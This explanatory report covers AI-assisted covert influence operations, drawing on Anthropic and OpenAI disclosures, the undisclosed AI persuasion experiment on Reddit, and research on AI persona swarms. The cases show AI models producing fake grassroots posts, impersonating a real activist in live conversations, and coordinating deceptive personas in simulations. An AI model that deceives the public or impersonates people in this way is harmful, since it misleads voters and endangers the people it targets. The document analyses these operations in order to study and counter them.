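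The service ran at least four campaigns for different clients. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business, while others supported political figures in Kenya. They interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no post went viral. The operator seems to have cared more about lasting contact than sudden attention. The count of real accounts does not show how many people replied or changed their minds.

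### Three later operations

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosures describe a much simpler operation in Kenya. One person asked Claude for political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and told it to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The operator had already chosen the messages, so Claude mainly wrote many different versions of them. The person also used the template to advertise shops. Anthropic put the campaign in Category One of the Breakout Scale because it found no sign that the posts had reached real people.

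The operation behind the false news site Malaysia Pulse, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, was far more elaborate. Its operators used Claude to build a commercial platform that managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X. They loaded it with census data, election results and millions of voter records, and used them to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies by sensitive issues such as race, religion and royalty. Spread evenly, 1,000 accounts would give each constituency fewer than five, hardly enough to imitate local opinion. The accounts were better suited to inflating numbers. Operators could use the platform's dashboard to set how many artificial views a target would receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account.

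The operators' own dashboards recorded millions of views and likes for one senior official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into real communities, and rated it Category Two.

A third operation impersonated a real activist instead of inventing a crowd. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then told it in Persian that it was now him. Claude held live political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators also sent a made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts and analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

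This persona started with trust that the activist had built up over years, which an invented persona would have had to earn. People in contact with the persona also took a greater risk than someone who reads a fake tweet, because Iranians can face arrest for contact with the opposition. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, which reflects its spread, not the possible harm to these people.

Anthropic says most of the content it found in its influence cases drew little or no real engagement. In several cases, Anthropic shut down the operation before it had built an audience, so this record doesn't show how well those operations would have done if left alone.

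### The Reddit experiment

The University of Zurich experiment on r/ChangeMyView is a rare test of undisclosed AI accounts on real users. In this Reddit debating forum, posters who reconsider an opinion award a "delta" to the comment responsible. The AI accounts commented on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short preliminary write-up, describes the method.

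The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of comment. For the generic kind, models saw only the post. For the personalised kind, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. For the third, they trained a model on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts for each post, and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning comment for harmful content before it was posted.

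| Comments | Share that earned a delta (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% (13 to 25) |
| AI, generic | 16.8% (12 to 23) |
| AI, trained on successful comments | 9.0% (5 to 14) |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% (2 to 3) |

The researchers concluded that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. Random assignment makes the three kinds of AI comment comparable with one another, and the results suggest that personal details added little, as in the 19-model study. The comparison with humans lacks this support because ordinary users chose which posts to answer, and most presumably wrote one draft, not 16. The researchers also excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which may have been harder to argue about. They partly addressed the concern about careless commenters by comparing the AI with users who had earned at least 30 deltas.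 The personalised comments had a higher success rate than 98% of those users.

Missing data is another problem, since the researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because of later deletions. If none of those posts had produced a delta and each group lost the same share, the success rate of the personalised comments would fall from 18% to about 8%, still well above 2.7%. A delta is also a public courtesy in a forum devoted to awarding them, and nobody asked the posters weeks later what they believed.

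The accounts' false identities may also have helped. They included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

The forum's moderators objected that the researchers had manipulated people without their consent and broken the forum's rule against AI-written comments. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, arguing that the study was valuable and its risks minimal.

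The defence has some merit, because people who know they are arguing with a bot may react differently. But it doesn't explain why the researchers failed to consult the moderators, who say they willingly help researchers who approach them first. It also doesn't justify inventing a rape victim. Velez and colleagues later tested hidden persuasion on people who had at least signed up to use an experimental assistant. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Reddit experiment unethical but defend the need for open experiments. Gilbert also worries that people may stop debating on the forum if they suspect the other side is a bot.

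### From fake crowds to swarms

In their January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues argue that these methods could develop into swarms that threaten democracy. They reason that language models make convincing personas cheap to create, that agents can coordinate those personas with little supervision, and that the personas can settle into real communities, where their apparent agreement changes what the real members believe.

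There is strong evidence that fake personas are cheap. One person in Kenya could order 50 tweets at a time, and the Istanbul company's platform managed about 1,000 accounts. Experiments have also shown that small open-weight models on ordinary computers can write short political messages for different personas, but these experiments establish only the cost of the text and not the cost of a whole campaign.

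Evidence that AI agents can coordinate without human direction comes mainly from simulations. Orlando and colleagues placed 10 AI operators among 40 AI agents that played ordinary users, and told the operators to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version the operators knew only their goal. In another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to propose strategies for the group. Knowing their teammates produced almost as much coordination as the meetings did. The operators shared one another's posts and their messages grew more alike, though they had no instructions on how to cooperate. The ordinary users were also language models, so the study doesn't show whether people would be fooled.

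A test of an Anthropic model gives the forecast less support. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was more capable than earlier models but still needed substantial human direction for most steps of a campaign, and could not manage personas and networks effectively by itself. Newer models may do better. The version of Mythos Preview with safety training refused from the start.

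Some evidence supports the claim about infiltration. The 100-persona service kept up contact with real accounts, and the Zurich researchers report that no forum user voiced a suspicion that AI had written their comments, though a person reviewed each one. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to map social networks, find vulnerable communities and run millions of small tests to see which messages work. Nobody has documented an operation that does all this. Swarms would also be harder to run in many African languages, because models perform much worse in them than in English, but automated moderation is less reliable in those languages for the same reason.

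The last step, from apparent agreement to changed opinions, is the least certain. Experiments on conformity make it plausible, but Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that the best-known real case, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They also note that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They attribute some of the campaign's limits to human labour, which AI could replace, but more convincing fake accounts would not necessarily reach the other 99% of users.

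*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of mass persuasion. In the main runs, 1,000 AI operators tried to influence 10,000 simulated civilians. The researchers repeated each run without the operators and subtracted the change in opinion that occurred anyway. On a scale from 0 to 10, the operators raised trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 each, and lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. These are small shifts for a campaign with one operator for every ten civilians.

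Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion, and the rule that changes a civilian's opinion shows why. Each time a civilian sees a relevant post, the simulator calculates:

Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is how persuasive an AI judge finds the post, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, *u* is how readily the civilian changes opinion, and *r* is a weight that shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again. The remaining terms are how fast opinion on the subject can move (*λ*), the direction of the post (*d*) and the judge's confidence (*γ*). The researchers therefore assume that posts persuade, and the simulation calculates how the effects add up. No term represents how many different accounts agree, so the simulator can show how a campaign spreads but cannot test whether synthetic consensus persuades people more than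 the separate messages would.

Outside commentators have mostly treated the *Science* article as a warning. One expert quoted by FlowingData (2026) spoke of "the future this paper imagines". The most useful follow-up, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), has the same lead author and reports no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It proposes four levels of automation, which the last column of this table applies to the cases above.

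| Level | What the AI does | Closest known case |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content | Writes, translates or varies messages for human operators | The Kenyan tweets |
| Coordinated personas | Speaks through many distinct accounts, mostly under human direction | The platform aimed at Malaysia |
| Adaptive campaign | Changes messages or targets in response to reactions, with less supervision | The 100-persona service, in part |
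| Goal-revising swarm | Also changes its own intermediate goals and reassigns tasks | None |

The 100-persona service only partly fits the third level. Claude chose how each account should respond to a post, but Anthropic does not report that Claude revised the campaign's strategy based on what worked.

In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues predict some harms that do not depend on changing anyone's mind. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist into withdrawing from public life. People who learn that many accounts are fake may also start to dismiss real ones, so an operator who mainly wants to spread distrust might welcome being exposed. Schroeder and colleagues describe these outcomes as conditional. Platforms would have a commercial reason to act if users began to leave, and people may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets.

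Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed teams of people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. A model would draft and translate messages, and local activists or influencers would choose among them, adapt them and post them from their own accounts. Those people would bring local knowledge and a reputation that a new persona lacks. Some might sincerely agree with what they post, and the campaign could then look like a spontaneous movement without using any fake people.

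## Who directs these campaigns and what they want

The people who want to persuade the public often have someone else type the prompts. A ministry may pay a firm to run a campaign, and the firm may pass the daily work to someone in another country who never learns who the client is. The people in charge fall roughly into four groups, which overlap when one hires another.

| Who is in charge | What they usually want | How they stay hidden | Example |
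|---|---|---|---|
| State bodies | Support for their government, damage to its rivals, silence from its critics | Front organisations and local voices | Iran's Islamic Culture and Communications Organization |
| Contractors | Payment | A working advertising or technology business | LKM, the French agency behind about 70 false news sites |
| Parties and movements | Votes, recruits or a rival's defeat | Openly, or through posts that seem to come from ordinary citizens | The People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran |
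| Lone operators | A favoured party's success, money, or both | Disposable accounts | The producer of invented Bengali news |

Anthropic published nine influence cases in September 2026. Four trace back to states, two to firms that sell influence, one to an exiled movement and two to individuals with no known sponsor.

### From the client to the model

A campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian whom Argentina had arrested as the alleged leader of a cult, shows several links of such a chain. OpenAI later banned ChatGPT accounts in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and elsewhere that wrote articles and comments in his favour. The user in Pakistan was connected to an influence-for-hire operation and pasted in someone else's orders, which required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports. A Russian-speaking user had ChatGPT translate further orders into English, apparently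 for a colleague of the user in Pakistan. OpenAI does not identify who paid for the work. Rudnev's followers are the obvious suspects because they stood to benefit, but that does not prove they ordered it.

Investigators usually start with posts and accounts and work up towards whoever directs the campaign, and the evidence gets weaker as they go. An AI company can see what an account generated, so an exact match with a published post is close to proof of where the text came from. The match may not show how the text got from the AI account to the post. OpenAI matched text generated by a user linked to Rybar, the Russian propaganda network, to posts on various X and Telegram accounts, but could not tell how the text had reached them.

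Identifying the user is harder because most users in banned countries hide their location with a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country. Investigators then look at the language of the prompts, the hours when the user is active and anything the user reveals by accident. In one case, OpenAI found accounts writing emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, but the users prompted in simplified Chinese characters, which are typical of mainland China, not Hong Kong. Such clues suggest where someone learned to write, but investigators generally need internal documents or outside witnesses to identify the person's employer.

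The client is usually the hardest to establish. If *p*₁ is the probability that the posts came from a certain account, *p*₂ the probability that the account then belongs to a certain firm, and *p*₃ the probability that a certain ministry then hired the firm, the probability that the whole chain is right is:

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

With values of 95%, 90% and 50%, *P* is about 43%, so a headline naming the ministry would more likely be wrong than right, even though most of the investigation was sound.

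AI companies rarely give such numbers, and instead call something "likely" or say they have "high confidence". They also keep much of the underlying account data private. Outsiders can check published posts and web addresses, but they mostly have to trust the company about who used the accounts.

### Contractors and their sales pitches

Hiring a contractor lets a client deny involvement and provides skills the client may not have. Many contractors also do ordinary commercial work, which can help investigators recognize that a contractor is involved. OpenAI (2025) described an operation that promoted an African news brand and also produced advertisements for unlicensed online gambling in Russia, which suggested that it was run by a company with several customers.

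Contractors' documents show what services they offer, but not always whether anyone bought them. The Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that included running social media accounts, paid articles in French-language media and a bilingual "investigative" website about Africa. The user also had it edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team, with local agents and large public events. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals. The Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no sign that it got one.

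Contractors and employees both have a reason to exaggerate their results, since their income depends on looking effective. Much of what AI companies know about these campaigns comes from progress reports that operators asked a chatbot to polish for their superiors. These reports are good evidence of what the operators were told to do, but much weaker evidence of what the campaigns achieved.

### Russia's radio station and research centre

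The user in Bangui who ran content and staff for Radio Lengo Songo was a Russian speaker working for Russian interests, but the station seemed Central African to listeners. Most of the material Anthropic sampled praised the country's government and the Wagner mercenary group, and attacked France and the domestic opposition. The user coordinated with Russian state media and traded airtime for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. This helped get the material onto the national broadcaster too.

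Besides broadcasting, the user kept files on opposition politicians, drafted statements for the Russian cultural centre in Bangui and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. The user also asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against them. Claude refused, and the user attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.

Anthropic links the user to Politology, the influence branch of Wagner and its successor, Africa Corps. It also reports an assessment that Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of Politology in late 2023, but doesn't say who made that assessment. The links below the intelligence service are better supported, because investigators at All Eyes On Wagner, who tipped off Anthropic, independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. Anthropic put the operation in Category Four of the Breakout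 Scale because local news outlets carried its content and it aired daily on FM radio.

Politology may also be behind a campaign in Latin America. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts whose users ran the "Social Research Center", which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the evidence suggested a connection to Politology, but that OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a particular group. The centre hired local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of what it published was research they had done in good faith.

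The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. In one case, its operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake email from the education authorities in Lima, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. Stories about it appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated the campaign Category Five, the highest rating it has given to an operation it disrupted, and warned that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

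The language model played a small part in this. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unnamed superior, but also to prepare fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Forging an email to schools takes very little AI. The front organisation and the real people who worked for it were more useful, and Wagner's operators were setting up such fronts before chatbots existed.

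### Three Iranian bodies and an Emirati file

Anthropic's Iranian case covers three accounts, each belonging to someone working in or for a different propaganda institution. The users had different jobs, but all three described their work as part of a "soft war" to shape opinion at home and abroad.

- The user at the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which is part of the culture ministry, planned. Claude helped to write a nine-part programme of influence abroad, as well as arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral.
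- At a seminary in Mashhad, a "command room" of the regional Islamic Propaganda Office ran a content factory called Catapult. Dozens of activists rewrote the security services' public bulletins in the voices of personas with no visible link to those services, and paid to promote the results on more than 100 Iranian channels.
- A director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory generated messages in the voice of a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, false claims from this operation carried the names of American think tanks such as RAND and Brookings.

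Anthropic had unusually good evidence of who these users were. They used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around the block on access from Iran, then told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. Their documents carried official footers, and public sources confirmed the roles of several of them. It is less clear how many of their plans were carried out, though Anthropic found some of the content on channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards. Many of those channels address Iranians, so the government may be spending much of its effort on its own citizens, even though it calls the work a war against foreign enemies.

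The operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had a narrower audience in mind. One user kept a standing instruction file that told Claude to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, across the world. About 300 fake influencer accounts supplied the public side of the campaign. The rest of it aimed at institutions:

- a front charity that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports written for the state;
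- speeches for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, neither of which was to mention the UAE;
- personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists;
- dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan.

Anthropic has high confidence in the link to UAE officials. The instruction file named senior officials as the intended readers of the work, and Anthropic reports that the user also paid for the network of fake accounts. The payments would be stronger evidence, because a file can name officials who never asked for the work. However, Anthropic has not published the records behind its finding about the payments.

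Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the speeches were delivered. In its summary of trends, it mentions ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session of the Council, but in its description of the case, it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. The difference matters because a few minutes of testimony to diplomats from someone who seems to be an independent Sudanese witness could do more for a government than 300 fake accounts. Such testimony would still rank low on the Breakout Scale unless the press or a politician took it up.

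### China's "cyber special operations"

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked it for help discrediting Sanae Takaichi, soon to be Japan's prime minister, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included sending Japanese politicians fake emails from foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report that was clearly about the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead with other tools.

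The user had ChatGPT edit many such reports on what they called "cyber special operations". OpenAI searched the internet for traces of the activity the reports described.

| Claim in the user's reports | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| The campaign against Takaichi launched a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" | A small number of posts with the hashtag from late October, almost all with little or no engagement |
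| Operators spread a false story that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a campaign in 2023, and an X account from that month posed as Jie's funeral committee |
| False complaints led X to restrict the account of the critic Hui Bo | X had restricted the account, but OpenAI could not confirm why |
| Operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing public to check it against |
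| One province had 300 operators | No independent confirmation |

A rare hashtag in a private report also appeared online, which is strong evidence that the user knew the campaign from the inside. It doesn't show that every claim in the reports is true. The claims of failure are probably more reliable than the others, since an official has little reason to invent them. According to one report, of more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, fewer than 150 posts (less than 0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments.

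Persuasion was only one aim, and perhaps a minor one. The reports described more than 100 tactics, many of which were meant to exhaust or frighten critics. Operators reported dissidents' accounts for invented offences, and plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. Such a campaign succeeds if a dissident stops posting, even if nobody's opinion of the Chinese government has changed.

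OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two smaller groups of accounts that also probably originated in China. The first wrote comments and comic strips blaming data centres for rising electricity bills, which fake accounts posing as Americans posted on X. OpenAI thinks this group was probably a social media team at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and told ChatGPT to draw Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. Its users wrote like people in China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. Accounts linked to this group also spread a false story that someone had stolen ChatGPT users' data.

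OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres and one of the campaigns attacked it by name, but its findings are modest. It rated the activity Category One and found little or no engagement with most of the posts. Some comments linked to genuine news reports on power prices, so readers were deceived mainly about who was speaking. Americans who object to data centres had their own reasons long before these posts. A foreign government's attempt to join an argument does not show that it started the argument or that either side is wrong.

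### The US midterms of November 2026

Before the midterm elections of 3 November, a person familiar with US intelligence told Drozdiak, a Bloomberg reporter, that Russia, China and Iran had different aims. Russian operators tried to discredit individual members of Congress who had supported Ukraine. Chinese operators concentrated on races that mattered for policy towards China, and Iranian operators tried to undermine trust in American elections as a whole. Two people familiar with the intelligence called Russia the most aggressive of the three. A Chinese embassy spokesperson said that China opposes political disinformation.

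US intelligence concluded in classified assessments that the Kremlin had authorised a new online campaign to deepen divisions among Americans, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which summarises reporting by The New York Times. Officials told the newspaper that the campaign looked smaller and less coordinated than some earlier Russian efforts, and that they had found no evidence of attempts to tamper with voting equipment.

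In September, a network posted two waves of apparently AI-generated videos on X and Bluesky, with false or unsupported claims about Democratic Senate candidates. Some imitated reports by CNN, the BBC or The New York Times. The targets included Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and candidates in at least eight other states. Graphika attributed the videos to Operation Overload, a Kremlin-linked campaign known for impersonating news organisations, and the October video that falsely accused James Talarico to a separate Russian operation, Storm-1516.

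There is less evidence that foreign operators used chatbots to plan campaigns against the midterms. Drozdiak reports that officials and researchers feared this because Russian and Iranian operators had used such tools elsewhere, but that it was unclear whether they were doing so for the midterms. The closest case is the Iranian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October. Its operators used ChatGPT to refine articles and write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. They placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. They wrote mainly about the conflict between Iran and the United States, though some material concerned American politics. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client, but could not name either.

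The US government also had fewer people looking for foreign influence campaigns after the Trump administration closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, arguing that their work curtailed free speech. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports weaker cooperation between federal officials, the states and technology companies. In a televised address in July, Trump warned that American elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and accused China of trying to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026) notes that he offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election.

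An official verdict on the 2026 vote could take a long time to become public. US agencies finished their review of the 2024 election in 2025, but it remained classified, and *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reports its conclusions only from anonymous sources. The agencies found that Russia, Iran and China all ran influence campaigns, and that Russia's was the largest and tried to help Trump. They found no evidence that any of the three successfully interfered. This finding is reassuring about the conduct of the election, but intelligence agencies study foreign governments and are poorly placed to measure whether a campaign changed voters' minds.

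### Movements and people working alone

A political movement can be as structured as a state agency. In the operation that impersonated an Iranian activist, Anthropic found that a committee approved the content, reviewers corrected it and passed it to managers, and users repeatedly wrote "per our contract". At least four of the users worked for official media outlets of the People's Mojahedin Organization's political front. Anthropic thinks the operation was probably centrally directed but could not verify this.

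The movement wanted a stronger position within the Iranian opposition, so its accounts attacked monarchists as well as the government. They replaced the slogan of the 2022 protests, "Woman, Life, Freedom", with the movement's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". The movement left its name out of early posts on its Instagram accounts so that they would look like neutral news. Followers could therefore come to trust an account before they had reason to ask whom it served.

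The motives of lone operators are often harder to determine. The person in Bangladesh who ran an automated operation producing invented news rotated through 29 Claude accounts and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The stories helped the Awami League and suited Indian interests, but Anthropic found no evidence that the party or any state had paid for them. This person may have been a loyal supporter, or may have wanted income from popular videos. The campaign in Kenya suited the governing coalition, which may or may not have known about it. Cheap tools make it more plausible that such people act without a sponsor, because one supporter with a laptop can now produce what once required a party's money. A large volume of content is therefore weaker evidence of a wealthy sponsor than it used to be.

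### Campaigning in the open

Parties and candidates also use AI under their own names. In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began phoning voters with an AI caller named Ashley, which could answer questions about Daniels's policies. Ashley told people it was an AI, and the campaign deliberately gave it a robotic voice. The same month, the party of Imran Khan, Pakistan's imprisoned former prime minister, played supporters a speech in an AI clone of his voice. The party said the speech was based on notes Khan had passed to lawyers, and a caption on the video identified the voice as AI.

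Both campaigns used AI to do work that a person would otherwise have done, and their audiences knew who was addressing them. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had commissioned the recording. The rival's campaign denied any knowledge of it, and Kramer later said he had meant to warn people about AI. Khan's party also used voice cloning, but Khan had agreed to the speech and listeners knew how the party had made it. Biden had not agreed to the New Hampshire calls, which hid their origin.

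A lawful campaign can be entirely one-sided, but it deceives people if its organizers hide who is speaking or paying, or say things they know to be false. By this standard, the Social Research Center deceived its readers even when its research was honest, because the sponsor was secret. The same goes for the comic strips about electricity bills. Whether each deception is also illegal depends on the country.

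Text messages are harder to judge. Suppose a party sends voters messages signed "Maria, volunteer", and a model writes every reply. The party has named itself, and Maria may be a real volunteer who supervises the conversations. But a voter who believes Maria is giving up an evening to answer questions will probably listen more patiently and feel ruder about not replying. I think the party should tell voters that a model is writing, because the signature influences them partly through a false belief. This would be a much smaller deception than an invented crowd, because voters would still know which party wanted their support.

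### What AI companies cannot see

OpenAI and Anthropic reported most of the covert cases above, and they can only monitor their own models. Chinese police units reported testing DeepSeek and Qwen, open-weight models they could run on their own machines. Storm-1516 probably ran versions of Llama on its own machines too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of operators who use several models, including a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator. Each company may then see only one step of the work and misjudge its purpose and scale.

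The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its examples are the most notable and novel it found, not typical ones. Outside tips also affect which cases the companies find. All Eyes On Wagner led Anthropic to the station in Bangui, and information from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan tweets. Countries where many journalists and researchers look for these campaigns are likely to appear more often.

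Russia, China and Iran may also be overrepresented because users there are easier to spot. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia or China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so a user there has to hide their location before writing any propaganda. A consultant in a permitted country who asks for 50 tweets about a local election looks much like any other customer. The cases from France, Turkey, Kenya and the UAE show that the companies catch some of these people, but nobody knows what share.

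Some people who direct these campaigns will never appear in AI companies' threat reports, because each company's investigators look for customers who misuse its chatbot. They would have no reason to ban the company's owner for telling the chatbot what to say.

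## Reach, cost and duration across a whole population

An experiment measures what happens to people who have a conversation or read an article, and most of a population will do neither. To estimate the effect on a whole public, multiply three numbers:

average shift = *r* × *e* × *d*

Here *r* is the share of the population that the message reaches, *e* is its immediate effect on each of those people, and *d* is the fraction of the effect that remains when it matters, such as on election day.

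The chatbots that beat professional persuaders moved opinion by 12.9 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If 1% of an electorate had such a conversation, the average across the whole electorate would move by about 0.13 points (0.01 × 12.9). Five to ten months later, the effect on each person had fallen to 1.9 points, about 15% of the original, which would reduce the average shift to about 0.02 points.

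Even these small figures are probably too high, because they come from participants who had agreed to talk and were paid for it, while *e* has to be the effect on the people the message reaches. Velez and colleagues point out that people who raise politics with a chatbot unprompted are likely to be the most politically engaged, and their views are usually the hardest to change.

Repeated conversations could raise these figures. Suppose each conversation adds 10 points and a third of that remains a month later. Someone who has one conversation a month would eventually settle at 15 points (10 / (1 − 1/3)) just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. This assumes that the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first, which nobody has shown. The eight-week experiment with a hidden instruction found no sign of the effect building up, though its messages were passing remarks.

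### From attitude points to votes

A shift in attitude changes someone's vote only if it moves them across the threshold between voting for and against. Suppose everyone in a town rates a proposal from 0 to 100 and votes for it if their rating is above 50. If a campaign raises every rating by 5 points, only people who started between 45 and 50 change their votes. Support rises by 10 percentage points if a tenth of the town started in that range, but by only 1 point if a hundredth did.

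This ratio varied between the experiments. On basic income, where few Americans have firm views, attitudes shifted by about 12 points and the share of people on the chatbot's side changed by 21 points. In the Canadian election experiment, a 10-point gap in candidate preference went with a gap of 8 to 10 points in vote share. Some of the people who change their minds will also not vote.

A tiny shift can still decide a close race. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 269 people could have reversed the result. If 1% of those voters, or about 60,000, had talked to a persuasive chatbot, fewer than one in 200 of them would have had to switch to change the outcome. In a race of the same size decided by five percentage points, about 150,000 people would have had to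 switch, more than twice the number who had talked to the chatbot.

This is a real risk, but a campaign can't easily plan for it, because nobody knows in advance which race will be that close and the other side can use chatbots too. The weather could also have changed the result of a race decided by 537 votes.

### How many people talk politics with a chatbot

The best data on reach come from one company. For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last full week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of conversations.

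Those shares rose sharply as the vote approached. On Election Day, about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The share concerning elections or voting was about ten times what it had been in September. The effect of an answer read on Election Day has almost no time to fade before the person votes, so *d* is close to 1.

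In 2024, election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of Anthropic's products, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the presidential election, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. Those figures included the use of software other firms had built on Claude, so they can't be compared directly with the 2026 figures.

A share of conversations is not a share of voters. In surveys by the research group Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in March and April 2026, between 3% and 4.4% of American adults said they had used Claude in the past week. Suppose each of them had 50 conversations in the weeks before the election, and 0.51% of all conversations, spread at random, were about elections. The chance that a given user had at least one would be:

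1 − (1 − 0.0051)⁵⁰ ≈ 23%

Since 4.3% of adults use Claude, that comes to about 1% of all adults. The true share could be lower, since political conversations probably cluster among people who care about politics, or higher, because of the rise near Election Day. Including other chatbots, especially ChatGPT, would increase the total.

Most of these users wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But Anthropic found that users asked for help deciding how to vote far more often in less prominent contests, such as those over judges or ballot measures. Chatbots also have the most potential to persuade people in these contests. In the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelics, bots arguing opposite sides left people without strong views almost 23 points apart, compared with about 3 points for Trump and Harris.

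Press interviews describe the same habit. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* recounts a New York Times report on people who photographed their ballots and asked chatbots to help fill them out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian, Robert Siebelink, who turned to Claude when he had 61 candidates to research. People who used AI this way said it let them vote with more confidence. These interviews show that some voters do this, but they don't measure how many.

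A campaign can't simply pay to put its message in these conversations, but it can publish pages for chatbots to find. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that strategists have begun to do so in formats that chatbots pick up more readily, such as bullet points. A chatbot's owner already has the audience and has far more control over what users read.

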